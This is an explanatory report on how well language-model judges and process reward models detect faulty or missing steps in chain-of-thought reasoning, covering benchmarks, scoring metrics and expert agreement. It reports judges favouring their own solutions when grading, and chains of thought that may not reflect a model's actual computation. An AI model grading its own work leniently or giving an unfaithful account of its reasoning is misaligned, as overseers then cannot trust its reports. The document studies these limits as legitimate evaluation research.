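# How reliable are language models as judges of whether chain-of-thought reasoning is valid and complete?

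## What a judge of reasoning checks and how its verdicts are scored

Large language models often write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought or chain, before they answer a question. A judge is a general language model prompted to grade whether each step in a chain follows from what came before, and whether the chain leaves out anything it needs. Judges are appealing largely because they save human labour. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), people spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems, or about two and a half hours per solution. Nobody can do that for every chain a model writes during training.

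*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), lists several tasks for a judge, which are to give a verdict on the whole chain, to find the first faulty step, and to give a verdict on a single step given the problem and the steps before it. Experimenters also have to choose what counts as a step. Many split the text at sentences or blank lines, so a step may be one sum in one data set and a paragraph of algebra in another.

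A process reward model does a similar job to a judge. It is trained to score each step of a chain, usually by adding a small component to a language model that outputs a number. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also includes models that write a critique before they rate a step, which makes them much like judges. The meaning of the score is a more troublesome ambiguity. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that it can be either the probability that the step is correct or the probability that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right answer. Because a model can recover from a bad step, the same step may deserve a low score under the first definition and a high score under the second.

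One use of these graders is to filter training data. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, had a judge rate the steps of about 159,000 worked solutions and picked 1,000 in which every step passed. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on those got 36.7% of test problems right, compared with 30.0% when trained on 1,000 solutions that other researchers had picked by rules of thumb such as difficulty and diversity. Another use is to supply rewards for training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to score proofs and used its scores to reward a proof-writing model. The proof writer then earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate math competition. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use judges to grade candidate proofs so that human experts have fewer bad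 ones to read.

Developers also monitor chains of thought for signs of how a model reached its answer or what it is trying to do. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought explicitly treated the chain as a way of interpreting the model. Interpreting a model this way requires more than sound logic in the chain, as explained below.

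### One word problem, several chains

Take a small problem. Two lamps cost 50 euros each. The shop takes 20% off the total and then adds 5 euros for delivery. What does the customer pay? A sound chain has three steps:

1. Two lamps cost 2 × 50 = 100 euros.
2. 20% of 100 is 20, so the discounted price is 100 − 20 = 80 euros.
3. Delivery adds 5 euros, so the customer pays 80 + 5 = 85 euros.

Each of these is a valid step, meaning that it follows from the problem, accepted facts (here, arithmetic) and the earlier steps.

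Step 2 could instead read, "A 20% discount takes 20 euros off any price, so the discounted price is 100 − 20 = 80 euros." This rule is false, since a 20% discount on 60 euros is only 12 euros. But because the total here is 100 euros, the customer still pays 85. Checking only the final answer would miss the mistake, and so would checking the sums with a calculator, because the mistake is in the words. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend mechanical checks wherever they are possible and regard a judge with a rubric as a fallback that yields weaker evidence. That seems right, but the lamp problem shows why the fallback is hard to do without. Lee and Hockenmaier note that right answers with invalid chains are easy to find on difficult problems.

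A mistake can also affect later steps. Suppose step 2 says that 20% of 100 is 25, which gives a discounted price of 75 euros, and step 3 adds 5 to reach 80. Step 2 is clearly wrong, but step 3 is harder to classify because its sum is correct and follows from step 2, yet it starts from a false number. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, call this an accumulation error and distinguish it from a "native" error, which is wrong in itself. The human graders in *Hard2Verify* marked any step that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* records only where the first error occurs, so it doesn't have to classify the steps that follow.

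Step 3 is valid under the definition above, although it does nothing to support the answer. A judge's score depends on whether the scoring convention counts such a step as faulty. A judge that flags step 2 and accepts step 3 has caught every faulty step if step 3 counts as sound, but only half of them if step 3 counts as faulty.

The wrong percentage could be a natural error, which a model makes by itself, or a planted error, which an experimenter inserts into a sound chain. Planting an error takes little work, and the experimenter knows exactly where it is. Somebody has to find natural errors first, but they are the kind a judge encounters in practice. Pandit and colleagues chose natural errors for that reason, arguing that planted ones may not resemble the mistakes models make.

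### Missing steps

A chain of reasoning can fail even if every statement in it is true, because it can be incomplete. A chain is complete when no inference that the conclusion needs is missing. All written reasoning leaves things out, so not every omitted step counts as missing. Consider this solution to the lamp problem: "The lamps come to 100 euros, or 80 after the discount. With delivery, the customer pays 85." It omits the calculation of the discount, but this is a routine omission because any competent reader can supply the calculation at once.

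Mathematicians routinely omit details. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022), drawing on an account by Don Fallis, describes gaps where the author has worked through the details but leaves some out, assuming the audience can do without them. Fallis distinguishes these from cases where the proposition does not follow in the way the author had in mind.

A two-line proof shows the more serious kind. The claim is that x² ≥ x for every real number x.

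1. If x ≥ 1, multiplying both sides by x gives x² ≥ x.
2. If x ≤ 0, then x² ≥ 0 ≥ x, so the claim holds for every x.

The two inequalities are correct for the cases they cover. The proof ignores the numbers between 0 and 1, where the claim is false. For example, if x = 1/2, then x² is 1/4. This omission is substantive because it leaves the conclusion unsupported. Frontier models make similar mistakes on much harder material. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a problem on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The proof set out to argue by cases but dealt with only one. Human graders marked the step as incomplete, but the judge Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it.

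Nie and colleagues included this distinction in the prompt that makes a model search for errors. The model should flag a gap if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. It should not flag omitted algebra that a reader can fill in mechanically. Shao and colleagues make a similar distinction with a three-point scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps.

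Neither scheme removes the borderline cases. Suppose a proof that n² + n is always even covers even n but forgets odd n. The claim is true and the repair takes one line. In their prompt, Nie and colleagues list a missing parity case as an example of a critical gap, but they also tell graders to ignore anything a reader could fill in mechanically, so two careful graders could disagree about this proof. The required standard also varies with the setting. Nie and colleagues demand full rigour for olympiad solutions, but for one set of research-level problems they accept a sketch that would satisfy an expert. Annotators can disagree even about trivial facts. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a statement that, roughly, a part of something is present in that thing, which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another did not.

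A missing step also makes the next step harder to classify. If we delete step 2 from the sound lamp chain, step 3 begins with an unexplained 80 euros. Lee and Hockenmaier would call that step valid, since the reader can still derive the 80 from the problem, but incoherent, since the preceding text does not lead up to it. A judge, like a helpful reader, may work out the missing premise, find that everything fits, and accept the step. This gap-filling does no harm when the omission is routine, but when the omission is substantive, the judge credits the chain with reasoning that is not there.

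### Three questions inside "causally valid"

Researchers who ask whether a chain is causally valid may mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same chain.

They may want to know whether each step follows logically from the earlier ones. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026), a benchmark for judges, calls this "causality". The lamp chain with the false discount rule fails this check at step 2, even though it ends at 85.

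Or they may want to know whether the chain as a whole supports the answer. In the proof about x², both inequalities are correct, but the argument still fails. One could mark the closing words, "so the claim holds for every x", as the error, and graders who label steps often do something like this. In *Hard2Verify*, a step earns no credit if it relies on a result that the solution has not properly justified. But to see the error in the proof, the judge has to think of a case that the text never mentions. Mittal and Arike treat the presence of the needed inferences as a separate property, coverage, which their judges rate from 0 to 4.

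The remaining question is whether the step influenced the model's answer. Even a logically perfect chain doesn't settle this, because the question is about the model's computation. A model could have arrived at 85 before writing the three sound steps, so that they had no effect on its answer, while another could have relied on the false discount rule. Nwadike and colleagues therefore distinguish validity, whether the steps are correct and fit together, from faithfulness, whether the chain reflects the information the model relied on. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured influence by restarting a model many times from points along its own chain. They found two similar-looking self-checks, one of which left the probability of the final answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. A step is consequential if it measurably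 shifts that probability.

Most experiments on judges test whether the reasoning is logically valid or whether it supports the answer. Human experts can assess both from the text, but testing whether the reasoning influenced the answer requires running the model again. Titles and abstracts are a poor guide to which of these an experiment tests. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that "faithfulness" often means logical consistency with the problem and earlier steps, while *C2-Faith* uses it to cover both causality and coverage. Do and colleagues use "causal" in a different sense, to mean that the judge sees only the steps up to the one it is grading, so later steps and the final answer cannot affect its verdict.

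### Scoring the verdicts

Once the steps have been labelled sound or faulty, two rates describe how well a judge performed. The catch rate is the share of faulty steps that the judge calls faulty, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound steps that it calls faulty. Both rates also apply to whole chains. A judge needs both a high catch rate and a low false alarm rate, since it could get a 100% catch rate by flagging every step or a 0% false alarm rate by accepting every step.

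Papers usually report these quantities as true and false positives, but they differ in which class they call positive. Pandit and colleagues count a correct step as positive, so their true negative rate is the catch rate. Nie and colleagues also count valid solutions as positive, so their false negative rate is the false alarm rate. Mittal and Arike count flawed steps as positive, so a false positive in their tables is a sound step that the judge wrongly flagged. Shao and colleagues use "high false-positive rates" to mean that models often accept bad proofs. Because "false positive" can mean either a false alarm or a missed error, the rest of this report uses "catch rate" and "false alarm rate" instead.

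Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the difference between the two failures. In *Hard2Verify*, human graders marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps as correct, which is 58%. A judge that accepts every step without reading it scores 58% accuracy. Two other measures expose it:

- Balanced accuracy = (catch rate + share of sound steps accepted) ÷ 2
- Balanced F1 = 2 × catch rate × share of sound steps accepted ÷ (catch rate + share of sound steps accepted)

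The share of sound steps accepted is 1 minus the false alarm rate. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two numbers, so it is zero if either one is. Some papers call it just "F1", but it differs from the ordinary F1 score, which uses precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right).

Here is how five imaginary judges would score on those 1,860 steps. The last column is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement explained below.

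| Judge | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 58% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 42% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lenient | 15% | 5% | 61% | 55% | 26% | 0.11 |
| Discerning | 70% | 20% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 0.50 |

The lenient judge misses 663 of the 780 faulty steps. Its accuracy is still higher than the coin's, but its balanced F1 is far lower. Even so, the judge is no less informative than a coin, since 68% of its flags are correct (117 of 171), while only 42% of a coin's would be. A balanced F1 below 50% indicates lopsided verdicts, and the two rates show which way they lean.

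Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the discerning judge, Po is 0.76. The judge flags 41% of steps as faulty and the human graders flag 42%, so by chance both would say "faulty" on about 17% of steps and "sound" on about 34%. That makes Pe about 0.51 and kappa about 0.50.

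*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* notes that "chance" has several definitions. If it meant that both graders flipped a fair coin, Pe would be 0.5 and the judge that accepts everything would score 0.16. Cohen's version calculates chance agreement from how often each grader gives each verdict, so that judge scores 0.

Self-consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked again about the same item, which differs from how often it agrees with people. A judge that accepts everything is perfectly self-consistent, but it disagrees with people whenever they reject an item.

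Process reward models output numbers, so their published results depend on the cut-off chosen, below which a step counts as faulty. Raising the cut-off tends to catch more faulty steps but also to flag more sound ones. Results also depend on whether the judge must assess the whole chain or name the first faulty step. In the lamp chain with the wrong percentage, a judge that flags only step 3 misses the original mistake. It is still correct that the chain is faulty, but it fails to name the first faulty step.

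Which rate matters more depends on what the judge is for. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate proofs of hard theorems and 50 are valid. A judge that rejects all of them is 95% accurate but finds no valid proofs, which is why Nie and colleagues object to using accuracy in research settings. The discerning judge would pass 40 valid proofs and 285 invalid ones, so experts would read about eight proofs for every valid one they found, compared with 20 without a judge. Raising its catch rate to 90% would reduce that to between three and four. The judge would still reject ten valid proofs, and if one of them settles an open problem, losing it would matter more than the reading time saved. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the false alarm rate, for example at 5%, before comparing catch rates.

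## Finding mistakes marked by human experts in ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it solutions in which people have already marked the mistakes. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large collection of such marks, PRM800K, in 2023. It has about 800,000 labels (positive, neutral or negative) on the steps of solutions that a language model wrote to competition problems. They built it mainly to train process reward models, and it is poorly suited to testing judges. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *ProcessBench* that PRM800K's first test set has only 90 complete solutions, while the solutions in the second all stop at the first faulty step. A judge could locate every mistake in the second set by always choosing the last step. Also in 2023, Tyen and colleagues released BIG-Bench Mistake, which marks the first mistake in chains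 of thought for tasks mostly outside mathematics, such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap.

### The ProcessBench task

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, released ProcessBench in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and for each one the judge must identify the first faulty step or say that there is none. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so the mistakes occurred naturally.

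One of the problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model correctly subtracted 360 to get cos 208°, but in the third step it wrongly used cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos 28°. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the right answer is 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open model trained to reason at length, caught the mistake by trying θ = 30°, which gives the two sides opposite signs.

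The experts who labelled the solutions in ProcessBench could mark a step as faulty for a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification that affects the solution's validity. The benchmark therefore includes substantive omissions as well as false statements. But Zheng and colleagues did not record the type of each fault, so we cannot tell from a judge's score which of the two the judge is better at spotting.

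For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, the share containing a faulty step rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% (259 of 500) on Omni-MATH. Grading the Omni-MATH solutions by their answers alone would therefore have passed more flawed solutions than sound ones. These figures describe open models from 2024, and better models may reach right answers through faulty steps less often.

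### How far the experts agreed

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam before they started. They still hesitated over solutions to problems they could not confidently solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed.

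The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that were kept. For a faulty solution, agreement means that all three named the same step.

| Collection | Right answers with a faulty step | First three experts agreed (faulty solutions) | First three experts agreed (sound solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
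| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The first three experts, who had the reference solution in front of them, all gave the same answer on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions. The figure drops to roughly 46% if we include the discarded solutions, on which they did not agree.

A judge's score on ProcessBench therefore measures how often it matches experts on solutions where the experts could agree. It doesn't measure how the judge would do on the discarded 30%, which are presumably harder or more ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding these solutions may bias the selection of problems. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use a judge on new solutions, because those can include ones that experts would disagree about.

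The published percentages also let us estimate a single expert's score. When the panel needed four experts, three of them matched the final label, and when it needed five, three did. On the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, a randomly chosen panel member would therefore match the label about 83% of the time (47.8% + ¾ × 25.6% + ⅗ × 26.6%). On the sound ones, the figure is about 94%. That gives a balanced F1 of about 88 on Omni-MATH, and the same calculation gives an average of about 91 over the four collections. This estimate is biased upward because the experts' own votes helped to set the labels. The labels can therefore measure little improvement in a judge that already scores around 90.

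Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) settled disagreements differently in *LSR-Ben*, a similar test for science and logic. Annotators who disagreed read each other's reasons and reconsidered, for up to two rounds. Only about 15% of solutions were discarded, and all three annotators agreed on between 72% and 92% of the rest, depending on the field. Discussion can correct oversights, but annotators may also defer to whoever is most confident, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels are better.

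### ProcessBench scores from 2024 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues score judges by balanced F1. A judge gets credit for a faulty solution only if it identifies the exact step that is wrong. The scores below are averages over the four collections.

In December 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. All but one of the process reward models did badly, scoring between 26.6 and 42.1. The exception, which Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels, scored 56.5. The weaker ones were trained on automatic labels that estimate whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, but faulty steps often lead to right answers too, as the Omni-MATH figures show.

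GPT-4o's score fell much more than o1-mini's on harder problems. It dropped from 79.2 on GSM8K to 53.5 on Omni-MATH, where GPT-4o located the mistake in 45% of faulty solutions and wrongly rejected 34% of sound ones. The small models erred in opposite ways. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted every sound solution but located only 8% of the mistakes, whereas Llama-3.1-8B rejected 94% of the sound solutions.

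The most recent scores come from Sun and colleagues, who ran newer models on ProcessBench for comparison with their own test. They ran each model with and without "thinking", the long reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| Judge (tested 2026) | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
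| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |

All of these scores are below the 87.9 that o1-mini got in 2024, even though GPT-5.5 is far better at mathematics. This doesn't show that judges have got worse, because the two teams ran their tests separately and got different results even for the same model. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 when Zheng and colleagues took a vote over eight answers, and 52.6 when Sun and colleagues averaged three runs. The labels also leave little room for scores above 90.

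Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 is stricter than the annotators. Sun and colleagues did not break down its mistakes on ProcessBench, but they did on *LSR-Ben*. With thinking turned off, GPT-5.5 objected to a step before the one the annotators had marked in 42% of the faulty solutions, and missed the marked step in only 18%. It also rejected between 25% and 44% of the sound solutions, depending on the field. Sun and colleagues count every early objection as an error by the judge, but some may be real mistakes that the annotators overlooked, especially as the *LSR-Ben* annotators had bachelor's degrees rather than doctorates. Unless experts recheck the disputed steps, we can't tell how many of GPT-5.5's objections are correct.

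Scores were lower outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* has 3,595 solutions to problems in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. With thinking enabled, Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 64.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9. Specialised knowledge can't be the only obstacle, because Gemini scored lowest, at 50.1, on deductive puzzles designed to require no outside knowledge. The solutions to these puzzles were the longest in the set, averaging 21 steps, which may have made the first mistake harder to locate.

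The best process reward model in these tests was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.4 on *LSR-Ben*. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still listed a model from that family as the strongest on ProcessBench among the process reward models it compared.

### Harder problems and stricter labels in Hard2Verify

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, and the models that generated the solutions were weak by 2025 standards. Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test how well judges assess strong models' work on hard proofs. It contains solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. In 78.5% of cases, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench, the task is open-ended, such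 as a proof, so the judge cannot simply compare the answer with one it has memorized.

Fifty-two annotators, who had the official solutions, graded the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify. A typical solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and each went through three rounds of review. Unlike ProcessBench, Hard2Verify does not report how often the annotators agreed before review, so we can't estimate how well a single expert would score. The annotators could also use language models for help. This could have biased some labels towards what such models notice, although the reviews should have limited the effect.

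The labels are strict. The annotators rejected every step that builds on an earlier mistake, and they accepted a phrase like "the second case follows similarly" only if they had checked that it does. If a proof omits a whole case, no sentence contains the mistake, so the annotators marked the conclusion as wrong. A judge that flags an earlier step, where the missing case should have appeared, has found the flaw but gets no credit for its location.

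The strictness has a large effect on the numbers. The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions were flawed. The flawed ones contain 780 faulty steps, so only about one faulty step in five is the first mistake in its solution. Many of the others are presumably wrong because they build on it. A judge that spots the first mistake can mark the steps that depend on it without further insight, because the prompt explains the rule, but one that misses it will probably miss those steps too. The catch rate for steps therefore gives extra weight to early mistakes that many later steps depend on.

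Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges and process reward models, seven of which are in the table. The first three columns of figures show how well each one judged every step, and the last shows how well it identified the first faulty step.

| Judge (2025) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
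| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 61.7% | 5.5% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 22.1% | 10.5% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open) | 10.1% | 1.6% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 did well, catching 614 of the 780 faulty steps and raising 61 false alarms. About 91% of its objections were correct, and only 14% of the steps it accepted were faulty. If we count a solution as rejected when the judge objects to any step, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions and 6 of the 42 sound ones. With so few sound solutions, rejecting one more or one fewer would change the share wrongly rejected by more than two percentage points.

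### Why weak judges accept almost everything

The catch rate falls sharply down the table, while the false alarm rate stays low. Weaker judges rarely object, rather than objecting more often at random. GPT-4.1 flagged only 129 of the 1,860 steps, and it was right about 110 of them (85%), which is not much worse than GPT-5. But its approval was almost no evidence that a step was correct, since 39% of the steps it accepted were faulty, compared with 42% of all steps.

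Models can score much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on the same task in Hard2Verify, where it located the first mistake in only 2 of 158 flawed solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Harder problems are one likely cause, but Hard2Verify also has more open-ended tasks, stricter labels and solutions written by stronger models. Pandit and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

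Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking of the judges roughly matches their ability to solve hard problems. They suggest that a judge may need a certain level of problem-solving ability before it can check solutions at all. This is plausible, because a judge that cannot follow an argument has no specific objection to make and little reason to reject a fluent proof by a frontier model.

Another possible cause is that judges don't really check the steps. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, looked at what a small judge, Qwen3-8B, wrote when it got ProcessBench items wrong. In one solution, a step simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The judge repeated the error in its explanation and approved the step. When it wrongly rejected a sound step, it had often treated a matter of style as a mistake, such as which side of a rectangle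 the solution called the length.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model had settled on its verdict before writing the explanation. To test this, they recorded the model's internal activity at the paragraph break just before it discussed a faulty step, and calculated the average difference between cases where it went on to reject the step and cases where it went on to accept it. Adding that difference to the model's activity at paragraph breaks made it stricter, and it then recalculated the sum correctly and rejected the step. But applying the adjustment everywhere also made the judge worse at accepting sound solutions. This is good evidence that small judges have a general leaning towards acceptance or rejection that is separate from their ability to do the sum. It is weaker evidence about frontier judges, because the models tested had at most 20 billion parameters.

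Pandit and colleagues also examined Seed-OSS-36B, ByteDance's open judge, and found that it tended to accept claims that the solution had only partly justified. For example, it accepted the Claude Sonnet 4 proof that covered only one case. The annotators also criticized that proof for applying a theorem about how multiples of a number spread out without stating the estimate it needed.

The other example was Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to a problem from the 2023 Olympiad shortlist. It showed that two expressions were equal for a single input and then treated them as the same polynomial, with matching coefficients. This does not follow, since x² and x, for example, are equal when x = 1 but are different polynomials. The judge approved the step without mentioning the error. In both examples, the judge had to detect that a true statement did not justify the conclusion drawn from it, which is harder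 than detecting a false statement.

### Judging every step and naming the first mistake

Every prompted judge in the table did worse at identifying the first mistake than at judging all the steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped by more than 30 points. This is partly because the task is stricter. A judge that catches four of the five faulty steps in a solution has a catch rate of 80%, but if it missed the first one, it gets no credit for locating the mistake. The solutions have about nine steps on average, so a judge that picked a step (or "no mistake") at random would score around 10 on this task, not the 50 that Pandit and colleagues treat as a random guesser's score.

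The wording of the request also matters. Pandit and colleagues compared asking a model directly for the first faulty step with asking it for a verdict on every step and then taking the first step it rejected.

| Judge | Asked for the first mistake | Asked about every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
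| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

Asking about every step helped the strongest judges and hurt some weaker ones. Pandit and colleagues think it forces the judge to look at each step more closely, which helps only if the judge can check the step. Gemini's false alarm rate also depended on how the question was asked. It rejected 20 of the 42 sound solutions (48%) when asked directly for the first mistake, but only 8 (19%) when asked about every step. Perhaps asking for the first mistake suggests that there is one.

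The same gap exists outside mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests judges on the actions of AI agents that use tools. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. Judges that did well on one task usually did well on the other (correlation 0.90), so either task can rank judges reasonably well, but first-error accuracy is more relevant to a developer who needs to know where a chain went wrong.

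### Longer thinking and repeated votes

Judges perform better when they reason more. Pandit and colleagues ran three models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and measured balanced F1 over all steps. From low to high effort, gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9, gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5 from about 76 to 85.8. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect on ProcessBench, although Gemini-3.8-flash gained only one point.

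Pandit and colleagues then tried to get the same gain by running gpt-oss-20B 4 to 16 times at low reasoning effort and taking a majority vote on each step. The votes were hardly better than a single run. Their explanation is that checking is sequential work, so one careful pass works better than many quick ones.

A simpler explanation is that voting only removes mistakes that vary from run to run. If a judge catches a certain faulty step in 30% of its runs, a majority of 15 independent runs will catch it only about 5% of the time. Judges on Hard2Verify fail mainly by being too lenient, so a majority vote would often accept the same faulty steps. Voting can still help where the mistakes are less consistent. On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that a vote over eight answers raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from about 58 to 61 and QwQ-32B-Preview's from about 49 to 71.5. The lower scores came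 from single answers in which the model always chose the most probable next word. That setting may hurt models that reason at length, so QwQ's gain probably exaggerates the benefit of voting.

A team can also pool the runs and reject a step if any run marks it as wrong. If each run has a 30% chance of catching a mistake, eight independent runs would catch it 94% of the time, but a 5% false alarm rate per run would grow to about 34%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify as a baseline for a method that checks a proof in parts. The pooled runs caught around 90% of the faulty steps. GPT-5 caught a smaller share in 2025, but the two figures are hard to compare because GPT-5 had only a single run.

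### Judges grading their own solutions

Three of the judges in Hard2Verify also wrote the solutions, and Pandit and colleagues found some sign that judges favoured their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the sound steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted more of the sound steps in its own solutions, though its rates varied less. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly every step, whichever model wrote it.

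Gemini was also worst at catching mistakes in its own solutions. Pandit and colleagues connect this apparent blind spot with earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. Gemini's mistakes may instead have been harder to see, since GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's solutions, and all three judges found Claude's mistakes the easiest to catch. The experiment did not control for difficulty, so separating the two explanations would require comparing judges on equally difficult mistakes.

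Pandit and colleagues used the same data to ask whether checking a solution is easier than writing one. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it later judged correctly. The second share was nearly always higher, which they take as an encouraging sign that a judge doesn't have to be as strong as the model it checks.

Comparing a model's judging score with its solving score is weaker evidence than it seems. A judge that accepts every step is right about only the sound steps, so its judging score equals its solving score. It can score higher as a judge by objecting occasionally, as long as most of its objections are correct. GPT-4.1 would manage this because its objections were rare but mostly correct, even though it missed 86% of the faulty steps. The share of faulty steps each model caught is better evidence, and it suggests that judging frontier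 models' proofs in 2025 required a model close to the frontier.

### The right step for the wrong reason

Both benchmarks test whether a judge can locate a mistake, not whether it understands it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that a judge can locate a mistake without understanding it. In one example, a solution miscounted the handshakes at a gathering. The judge flagged the second step, as the human annotator had, but its own correction gave 22 handshakes when the correct answer was 12. In another, the judge flagged the right step in the sum of a series but misunderstood the error.

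Tang and colleagues therefore made the test harder by also requiring the judge to write a corrected solution that reached the right answer. But they accepted any location within one step of the human label, because they had found many cases where the exact step was debatable. In one probability problem, the annotator marked step 2, but the confusion that caused the mistake was already present in step 1. This ambiguity is another reason not to give much weight to small differences between ProcessBench scores.

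The harder test lowered o1-mini's scores considerably, and most of all on difficult problems.

| Collection | Location only (Zheng and colleagues) | Location within one step, plus a correct solution (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 82.4 | 38.6 |

o1-mini failed to repair half of the mistakes it located on Omni-MATH, but it may still have understood some of them. A person can see why a proof fails without being able to repair it, and on olympiad problems the repair may be the harder part. So the second column probably understates how well o1-mini understood the mistakes, while the first overstates it because some correct locations were lucky. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, a range of more than 40 points on the hardest problems. A more direct test would compare the judge's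 stated reason with an expert's. Hard2Verify's published scores are not based on that comparison, and Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that a matching location on that benchmark is only a proxy for finding the true error.

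## Catching and locating a planted invalid step in the C2-Faith tests

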